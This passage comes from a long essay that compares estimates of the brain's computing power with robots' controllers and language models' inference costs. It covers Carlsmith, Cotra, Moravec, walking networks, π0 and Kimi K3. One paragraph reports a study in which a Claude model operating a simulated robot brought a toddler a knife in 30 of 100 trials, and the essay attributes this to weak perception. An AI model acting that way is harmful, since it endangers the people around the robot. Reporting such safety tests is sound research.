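The share is hard to guess because the visual cortex does much else. In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex. Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons from the same area in monkeys, and the image shown accounted for more than 15% of the variation in activity in only about half of them. The increase needed to reach human level is just as hard to guess, because people recognise far more than a thousand kinds of thing and the classifiers of the time did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of photograph.

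Most of the spread in the table comes from the two guesses. Even pessimistic values put the result only slightly above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so Carlsmith treats the exercise as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

### Imitating one cortical neuron

The highest figure Carlsmith discusses in detail comes from a study of a single neuron. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, fed it random signals at its synapses, and trained neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. In the version they published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, they put the necessary depth at five to eight layers.

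They traced most of the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, a molecule found at many synapses. Its effect depends on the voltage around it, so neighbouring signals can strengthen one another. When they removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range and 20 million times Moravec's 100 TRIPS.

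The study shows that a cortical neuron may respond to its inputs in a much more complicated way than the units of an artificial network do, but it is weaker evidence about how much computing a brain needs. The seven-layer network is only the smallest its designers found, and they thought a smaller one probably existed. It also imitates a computer model of a neuron responding to random signals, which may not resemble those in a living brain. And it ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it replaced.

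Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not do anything very useful with its complexity. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures. Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith asked about the idea, was very sceptical that it would work.

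### The limit set by energy

A figure as high as 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s comes close to a physical limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. One bit of memory holds either 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state where there had been two. Since total disorder cannot decrease, the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. The least energy for each erased bit is

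E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits because it turns two numbers into one, from which the original two usually can't be recovered. If each operation erased a single bit, 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this limit to about 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for the multiplying circuits of current chips, which erase many more bits along the way. Imitating every neuron with a network would take more FLOP/s than either of these lower limits allows.

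The brain does not have to compute this way, however. In theory, a machine can do any calculation with very few erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. A brain that did so could be doing work that would take an ordinary computer more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about the limit thought this was not the case. The brain's actual efficiency somewhat supports their view. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. At that efficiency, 20 watts can handle only about 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. Bits and operations are different units, but this range overlaps with most of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

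### Communication, and what Carlsmith concluded

Estimates that compare communication in the brain with communication in computers have produced conflicting results. Christiano loosely estimated how much information the brain can send over various distances, and found it similar to or below what a V100 chip can do. If the brain's computing power is in proportion to its communication, matching it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts had earlier compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and discusses the method only briefly.

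Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both are his personal degrees of confidence. The lower figure is the midpoint of his mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and the higher one is close to the energy limit. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and he knew of no consensus among neuroscientists about which models of a neuron are good enough.

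Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample. He found them through recommendations and personal connections, and he suspects that those willing to discuss the question leaned towards lower figures. Several told him that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition a researcher trained in.

Carlsmith's figure is for a machine with ample memory, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular machine could do the job. It does imply that raw speed was no longer scarce. In 2020, ten V100 chips, costing about $100,000, could together perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith says this doesn't mean AI as capable as a person is close, because somebody still has to create and train the software.

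### From running to training

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how many operations it might take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she used several facts about biology as guides, or anchors, for the estimate.

The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion seconds of learning comes to

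10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The highest anchor is evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals alive at a given time performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over some 10¹⁶ seconds. She put most of her weight between these extremes, on neural networks that need about as much computing as a brain to run. She estimated how much training data they would need, depending on how long it takes to tell whether an action succeeded. She also assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two or three years. From these estimates and forecasts of spending and chip prices, she calculated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

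The brain's speed matters less in this scheme than it did in Moravec's. A tenfold error in Carlsmith's figure changes the lifetime anchor tenfold, but using all of evolution instead of one lifetime changes the answer by a factor of 10¹⁷.

Erdil's lifetime figure of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the same calculation. He prefers this anchor because the genome cannot hold the strengths of the synapses, so he compares evolution to the search for a good design and training method, and a person's life to the training itself. On this view, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for someone who already had a learning method as good as the brain's, but the figure leaves out the computation needed to find that method. He also notes that 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations is very little for a network with 10¹⁴ connections, and infers that only a small part of the brain is active at any moment, which agrees with the low firing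 rates in Carlsmith's estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AI will not use computing the way brains do, so nobody can predict when AI will arrive from the amount a brain uses. He compared such forecasts to expecting human-level AI when computers first draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. He also argued that the computing required falls as researchers learn more. He treated Moravec's forecasts from the 1980s as an early case of the same mistake.

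Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was for setting bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it. If known methods would work at a certain scale of training, the date when that training becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a new discovery can only bring it forward. This defence fits Carlsmith's modest aim of finding an amount of computing power that is enough. But it assumes that known methods would succeed at that scale, which no measurement of the brain can establish. Cotra also published a most likely date, so Yudkowsky's objection to using the anchors as a forecast still applies.

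Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepted the comparison but arrived at a lower number. In *Thoughts on Hardware / Compute Requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which equals Moravec's 1998 figure, would probably be enough to run a human-level system at human speed. He reasoned that a chip could run the algorithms he thinks the brain uses directly, without imitating its neurons. Carlsmith's V100 example shows how much computation such a shortcut can save, but the shortcut requires knowing what the cortex computes, which is still in dispute.

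### Brain figures in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work that draws on brain estimates uses them to answer other questions. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes an economic model in which the computing available for training and running AI determines what share of work AI can do. The paper credits this idea to Moravec's 1976 essay and to Cotra. Users set the amount of computing that full automation requires, so the model shows what follows from an estimate but does not test it. Tasks become automatable as computing grows, but the model does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones, which is the distinction Moravec cared about most.

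Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts how many AI systems will have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that might lead people to treat them as having moral claims. One forecast divides the expected capacity of AI chips by the computing power each system uses. If each used as much as a brain needs, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would make the number of systems uncertain by a factor of 10,000. But Shiller expects demand, rather than computing power, to limit the number in most cases. Shiller forecasts hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and adds no evidence about brains.

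Sharma (2026) uses a central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a study of how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support. He takes the figure from earlier reviews, gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and uses it only as a unit. He estimates that the share of the world's data centres suited to AI could perform 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2024, and converts this to between 10⁵ and 10⁷ brains. Dividing by his full range gives 18,000 to 11 million, so his low end is about five times too high.

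Only one of these works derives a new estimate, and it is much higher. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes of memory. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in a sphere and found that many settled into long repeating patterns of spikes. Which pattern appeared depended on when each neuron first fired. In one experiment, they ran a group of five neurons from 221,551 different starting conditions. They propose that the brain stores memories as such patterns and calculate its capacity on that assumption.

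In support, Ma and Guo calculate that a brain with this capacity would be 79% efficient by Landauer's principle. That is hard to reconcile with Laughlin's estimate that synapses and cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. It would also require each operation to erase about 850 bits. A figure below the energy limit is physically possible, but that is not evidence that the brain comes anywhere near the limit. The simulations show what small model networks can do, but only recordings from living tissue could show that the brain stores information this way.

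## 1970s to 2026: the computing robots have used to walk, see and handle objects

If a robot can do a task, its computer is fast enough for that task, however much computing a brain needs to do it. Robots therefore provide a test of the one-MIPS view and of Moravec's figures without extrapolating from nerve tissue. The results are very different for moving and for seeing.

### Robots with about 1 MIPS

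The Stanford Cart, the subject of Moravec's 1980 thesis, was a wheeled platform with a television camera and a radio link to the laboratory's computer. Before each move, the camera slid along a rail and took nine pictures, which the computer compared to work out the distances to a few dozen features. The Cart then rolled about a metre. Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes, so a 20-metre indoor course took about five hours. On an outdoor run, the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third.

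The computer ran at about 1.5 MIPS. If the program had the machine to itself, each metre took

600 to 900 seconds × 1.5 million instructions per second ≈ 1 billion instructions.

At a walking pace of a metre per second, the same program would have needed about 1,000 MIPS. Computers of that speed were common by 2003, when Moravec reported that his newer mapping program could guide a robot indoors at up to two feet per second on 1,000 MIPS. That is 1.6 billion instructions per metre, not much more than the Cart used, but better methods had greatly improved the map. The new program measured about 10,000 distances every second.

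Marc Raibert, also at Carnegie Mellon, worked on balance rather than vision. In the early 1980s he built a machine with a single springy leg that hopped around a laboratory at up to 2.2 metres per second. A cable connected it to a Vax, a computer of about 1 MIPS, and an operator steered it. The program had three simple parts. One controlled the height of each hop, another placed the foot to control forward speed, and the third kept the body upright while the foot was on the ground.

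Brooks's group at MIT used even less computing power. Genghis, its six-legged robot from 1989, weighed about a kilogram and carried four 8-bit microprocessors, a type that typically executed a few hundred thousand simple instructions per second. The robot's program consisted of 57 small units that mostly ran independently. Genghis climbed over rough ground and followed people by sensing their body heat. Moravec rated a housefly at 100 MIPS, and Genghis walked like an insect with perhaps a hundredth of that, though a fly also has to see and fly.

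These two robots suggest that the one-MIPS view was roughly right about balancing and walking, at least for a machine that moves without vision. On Moravec's evolutionary argument, both should need a lot of computing because they are among the oldest animal skills.

### The 1998 ladder and the 2003 forecast

For seeing, Moravec listed what computer vision programs had achieved at each speed:

| MIPS | What a program could do | Examples |
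|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | – |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Navlab |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts from a bin |

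The 100-MIPS entry is well supported. In 1995 a program steered a Navlab van for about 98% of a 2,850-mile drive across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brake. The last entry is based on a search that takes an hour at 10 MIPS, or 36 billion instructions. At 10,000 MIPS the same search takes 3.6 seconds, still much slower than a person glancing at a cluttered table.

At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that programmers had refined by hand, but by 100 MIPS the programs had so many adjustable numbers that learning the values from examples worked better than setting them by hand.

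In 2003 Moravec used this record to forecast that 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide utility robots reliably through unfamiliar buildings, and that such robots were less than ten years away. He thought "universal robots" the size of people, with 10,000 MIPS and the ability to run programs for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2020. A second generation with 300,000 MIPS, which people could train, might follow by about 2033.

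He also knew that a commercial robot had to be more reliable than the best research robots of the 1990s, which could navigate office hallways for days before getting lost. Customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or ran over someone's foot. In his experience, they would accept a robot being out of service for a day only after it had worked successfully for six months.

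### Walking without vision

Most new walking robots learn to walk. A neural network receives the joint angles, the tilt and rotation of the body and the desired speed, and it outputs a target position for each joint. Engineers train it by trial and error in simulation and then copy it to the robot. In a simple network each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per update, so

operations per second = 2 × weights × updates per second.

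Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a network of this kind for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and described it in *Science Robotics* in 2019. The network had about 100 inputs, two inner layers of 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs, which gave it about 60,000 weights. At 200 updates per second, it used about 24 million operations per second, or 24 MIPS. Each update took 25 microseconds on a single thread of the robot's computer, so the network used that thread for only 5 milliseconds of every second.

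A humanoid can need even less. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has published training code for its G1 humanoid, including a walking network with about 31,000 weights that controls the 12 leg joints. The table compares it with larger networks from Nvidia and from the humanoid maker Figure:

| Controller | Weights | Updates per second | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, walking network for the G1 | 31,000 | 50 | 3 |
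| ETH Zurich, ANYmal, 2019 | 60,000 | 200 | 24 |
| Nvidia, SONIC, 2025 | 42 million | 50 | 4,200 |
| Figure, System 0, 2026 | 10 million | 1,000 | 20,000 |

(The Nvidia figure assumes the usual 50 updates per second and that every weight is used each time.)

In the least demanding case, blind walking therefore needs computing power within a factor of three of 1 MIPS. The two larger networks do much more than walk. SONIC copies a wide range of recorded human movement, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it reaches, carries and crouches. The smallest version of SONIC that Nvidia's researchers tried has 1.2 million weights and needs about 120 MIPS. None of these figures is a minimum, since designers have little reason to shrink a network that already runs easily on the robot.

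Training the network takes far more computing than running it. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about four hours on a desktop computer to train ANYmal to walk. Even at only 10¹⁰ instructions per second, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which would have taken a 1-MIPS machine more than four years. A 1970s computer could almost have run a modern walking program, but it was far too slow to train one this way. Raibert avoided this training by working out his three rules himself.

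### Computers for driving

Seeing has turned out to need much more computing power. Tesla's driving computer of 2019 could perform 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second, divided between two chips. If each operation is counted as an instruction, that is 144 TRIPS, over a million times as much as Navlab had. Nvidia rates its newer Drive AGX Thor at 1,000 trillion such operations per second. Some of the increase is needed because a car in a city has to recognise pedestrians, signals and other drivers' intentions, while Navlab only had to find the road.

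Tesla's computer is rated above the 100 TRIPS that Moravec estimated for the whole human brain, but it was not enough for driving. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have to replace the computer in the cars of customers who had paid for full self-driving. A person drives with only part of the brain, so Moravec's figure seems too low.

The comparison is weaker evidence against Moravec's estimate than it looks. An 8-bit operation is a smaller step than most computer instructions, and a chip rarely reaches its rated speed. Tesla's two chips were also meant to duplicate each other's work for safety. Most importantly, Moravec's estimate assumed very efficient programs, and driving networks are much less efficient. Nobody has written a driving program in Moravec's style, but one might need far less computing.

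### A humanoid's computer and what runs on it

Nvidia sells a related computer for robots, the Jetson AGX Thor, which went on sale in August 2025 at $3,499 for a developer kit. It is rated at 2,070 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half the operations because many weights are zero. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic without skipping, the speed is about an eighth of that, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A robot can therefore carry a computer that exceeds Moravec's 1998 figure for a human being and is within a factor of four of Carlsmith's central estimate. Its 128,000 megabytes of memory are far below the 100 million that Moravec thought the brain could hold.

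The programs that handle objects are mostly vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of the best documented is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. It has 3.3 billion weights, most of them from an existing model for images and text. Three camera pictures become 768 small patches, and with the instruction there are about 800 items to process, so one look at the scene takes roughly

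2 × 3 billion weights × 800 items ≈ 5 × 10¹² operations.

A smaller part of the network, with 300 million weights, then plans the next 50 movements in ten rounds of refinement, which adds only about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. The robot carries out half of these movements before looking again, about twice a second on the faster arms. The total is therefore about 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 10 TRIPS, the same as Moravec's 1988 estimate for the human brain.

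This is a thousand times the computing power Moravec expected a universal robot to need. It is also twice the 5 million MIPS he estimated for a monkey and a hundred times his estimate for a mouse. π0 can fold laundry and clear tables, but it cannot see and handle objects in a new place as well as a monkey can. Either the retina method underestimates animals' computing power or π0 uses its computer inefficiently. McCarthy would have chosen the second explanation, and Erdil's argument that brains have better algorithms for skills that evolved long ago also supports it.

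With the 10,000 MIPS of Moravec's universal robot, π0 would take more than eight minutes to process each look at its surroundings, which would make a robot about as slow as the Stanford Cart.

### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed robots that act without human control, for Epoch AI. In February 2026 they found navigation in commercial use, with robots delivering food, moving goods through warehouses and inspecting pipes under the sea. Most tasks that involve handling objects had not left the laboratory:

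| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | In regular use | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate for an hour, a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with items such as jeans |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Severe limits | About 52% average success on a set of tasks that included turning a key |
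| Assembling furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks and a person drives the screws |

They explain the gap partly by how much error each task allows. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Handling objects also involves contact forces, which simulators reproduce poorly.

Robots' success at navigation only partly confirms Moravec's forecast of utility robots by about 2013. He expected them to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but most of the indoor robots in the review work in fixed buildings they have already mapped. Industrial vehicles had relied on prepared surroundings since 1954, when a driverless cart began following a guide wire around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. By 2003 Moravec counted about 100,000 self-guided industrial vehicles, most of which needed very little computing because their owners had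 prepared the route.

His universal robots had not arrived. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen or take out the rubbish from start to finish. They consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate, but this is little evidence that it could fold shirts.

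Google DeepMind's robot model of November 2026 outperformed an earlier model on several of the harder skills. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% for taking a cup off a hook, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

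The model was also tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, while a second model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One failure in 25 is good for a research robot, but far less reliable than Moravec's customers demanded.

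General-purpose language models can now operate robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

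Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without moving any of the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Those three tasks and the walking task account for 40 of its 61 successes. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

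The pattern resembles Moravec's paradox, but the divide is no longer between reasoning and the skills of seeing and moving. Robots now walk reliably, but using their hands on awkward objects, especially soft ones, is still hard.

### Data, hardware or computing

In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robotic manipulation models typically took about 1% as much computation to train as the largest AI models in other fields. Training the robot model π0 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, while training the language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Training computation for the leading robot models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, but it had also grown for the other models.

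Even these figures overstate the computing used for robotics, because they include the training on text and images of any network that a robot model builds on. The largest amount used specifically for robotics was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. Many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, are missing because Epoch AI could not estimate their training compute closely enough.

Many of the best robot models come from companies that also build far larger language models, so Epoch AI infers that these companies could use more computing power to train robot models but would gain little from it. It suspects that the models are held back by a shortage of robot data and by limits in the hardware. This is a sensible reading, but the computing power needed to run the models could also limit them. A robot has to react several times a second, so its network must be small enough to run quickly,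 and a small network usually takes less computation to train. The 1% figure shows that companies have enough computers for training, but not whether robots have enough computing power to run larger networks.

There is a strong case that data is the limit. A language model can learn from much of the internet, but nobody has written down how a hand moves when it folds a shirt. Robots mostly learn such movements from people who operate them by remote control, repeating one task hundreds of times. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, by adding more demonstrations.

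If a person can do a task by remote control, using the robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough for that task and its control system is what needs to improve. This applies only to tasks that people have demonstrated, often slowly. More complicated hands are still a problem. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier Google model with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time, though it unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time. With simple grippers, it succeeded in 74 to 90% of its tests. The tasks were different, so the hands may not explain the whole difference.

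Robots also fail in simulation, where worn motors and weak batteries can't be the cause. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and as operators of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when operating the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 trials. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the same network had enough computing power to judge the situation from a written description, which points to a problem with perception.

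Sometimes a robot fails because it lacks a simple piece of knowledge. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both arms. All four leading language models in the test beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

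However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph, with very good results after five tries. Painting allows plenty of time between brush strokes, which suits a large model.

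A faster computer would still shorten the time a robot takes to finish a task, but so does better information about each movement. In one part of the test that 新智元 describes, a language model needed an average of 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes to finish a task, or about two minutes per decision. When the researchers stopped telling it how far each movement had missed its target, the averages rose to 35.6 decisions and 58 minutes, so that information had saved nearly half the time.

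One way around the delay is to let a large model supervise a small, fast one. Anthropic found that its language models handled objects far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly. Older language models interfered so much that the small model lost most of its performance. With the best recent ones, the pair does only slightly worse than the small model alone on tasks the small model already knows. The strongest supervisors also help with tasks that the small model cannot do by itself.

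More computing may also relieve the shortage of data. Nvidia trained a set of models called Cosmos to generate realistic video, and used them to produce training data for GR00T-N1. According to Epoch AI, the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T-N1.

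## 2022 to 2026: language models set against the estimates

If seeing and handling objects take most of a mind's computing, a machine that only reasons should need much less than a robot that folds laundry. The robot model π0 runs at about 10 TRIPS. Before language models, there was little to compare such a figure with, because no program reasoned well outside problems with fixed rules. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

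### Two operations per parameter

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, every parameter in use (parameter is the usual name for a weight in these models) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as in a robot's walking network, so

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

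*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) takes this rule from work Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The tokens a model reads count as well as those it writes, though it can read many at once and has to write them one at a time.

Only active parameters count toward the computation, because many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. The rest take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token.

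### A worked example

The companies that make the best-known models keep their parameter counts secret, so the example has to be an open-weight model, which anybody can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among these models in early December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), and further training of this kind does not normally change the number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

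Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its writing speed as 77 tokens per second. The computing it uses is therefore

2 × 104 billion × 77 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per second,

which is 16 TRIPS, or 16 million MIPS.

| Estimate for a human equivalent | Operations per second | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One-MIPS view | 10⁶ | 16 million |
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | 16 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 1.6 |
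| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 0.16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | 0.016 |

One MIPS is far too little for this way of reasoning. A 1-MIPS computer with unlimited memory would need 58 hours for each token, a little longer than McCarthy allowed it for analysing a whole picture. Moravec's later figures look generous by comparison. The model uses nearly the same computing power as π0, so on this first measure reasoning needed about as much as handling objects.

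The result could easily be a few times too high or too low. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, mentions a version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price, which would use up to 48 TRIPS. But 77 tokens per second is about 58 words per second, and people speak at two or three. Slowed to three words per second, the model would need only 0.8 TRIPS, less than Moravec's estimate from the 1970s. This comparison somewhat understates what a person does, since people can think without speaking. Each of the model's operations also combines a weight, usually of 4 bits, with an 8-bit signal, which is a smaller step than the operations in most of the older estimates.

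Closed models may be larger. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The computing power Kimi uses is therefore at least a fair guide to how much that level of ability can need. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. A model of that size would need 70 TRIPS to run at the same speed, still under Moravec's 1998 figure.

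### Memory, long inputs and shared machines

The rule covers only arithmetic, not memory. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 million megabytes, and somewhat more in practice because parts of the network use more than 4 bits per number. The 4-bit figure is a seventieth of the memory Moravec thought the brain had, but 18 times what one H100 chip can hold.

The chips also have to read at least 52,000 megabytes of active weights for every token, or 4 million megabytes per second at 77 tokens per second. An H100 can read about 3.3 million megabytes per second. A single conversation would therefore use less than 2% of one chip's arithmetic capacity but need more memory bandwidth than the chip has.

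Operators deal with this by running many conversations together, so that the chips read each weight once and use it several times. In the launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. If these were H100s running at their rated speed, they could perform 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, enough for at most 4,000 conversations at once. One copy of the model needs a large installation mainly because it takes up so much memory, and for any one user, most of the installation's arithmetic goes to other people's conversations.

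The totals are still very large. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled about 2 × 10¹² tokens a day in late 2025. If those models had 100 billion active parameters, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* calls too high for open-weight models, this would take 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 46,000 brains by Moravec's 1998 figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, so more chips account for only part of the growth.

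Long inputs add work that the rule misses. Before writing a token, a model compares it with the earlier ones, a step called attention. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts this separately, because the comparison itself uses no parameters. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the fuller formula for an ordinary model:

operations per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × tokens in the input × width of the attention step.

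Kimi K3 has 93 layers and an attention width of 12,288 (96 parallel units of 128 numbers each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*). At its maximum input of about a million tokens, the second term would be more than 11 times the first if every layer used ordinary attention. Moonshot AI used it in only 24 layers. The other 69 keep a running summary, which doesn't need more computation as the input grows. This reduces the second term to about three times the first at a million tokens, and to under 2% of it at 6,000. Other companies have made different choices. Epoch AI found that the delay before the first word grew with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for two Claude models.

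Language models also read much faster than they write. Erdil observes that many can read 50,000 words (about 67,000 tokens) in 10 seconds and then answer hard questions about them. At that speed, a model of Kimi K3's size would perform 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, slightly more than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

### Computing per finished task

The total number of operations for a whole job is a better measure of the computation reasoning requires than the number of operations per second, because a machine that writes 20 times as fast as a person speaks may write for an hour before it answers. Kimi K3 always produces a chain of reasoning before answering, and a harder problem usually needs a longer chain.

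The average request on OpenRouter had 5,400 tokens of input and 600 of output. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, it takes

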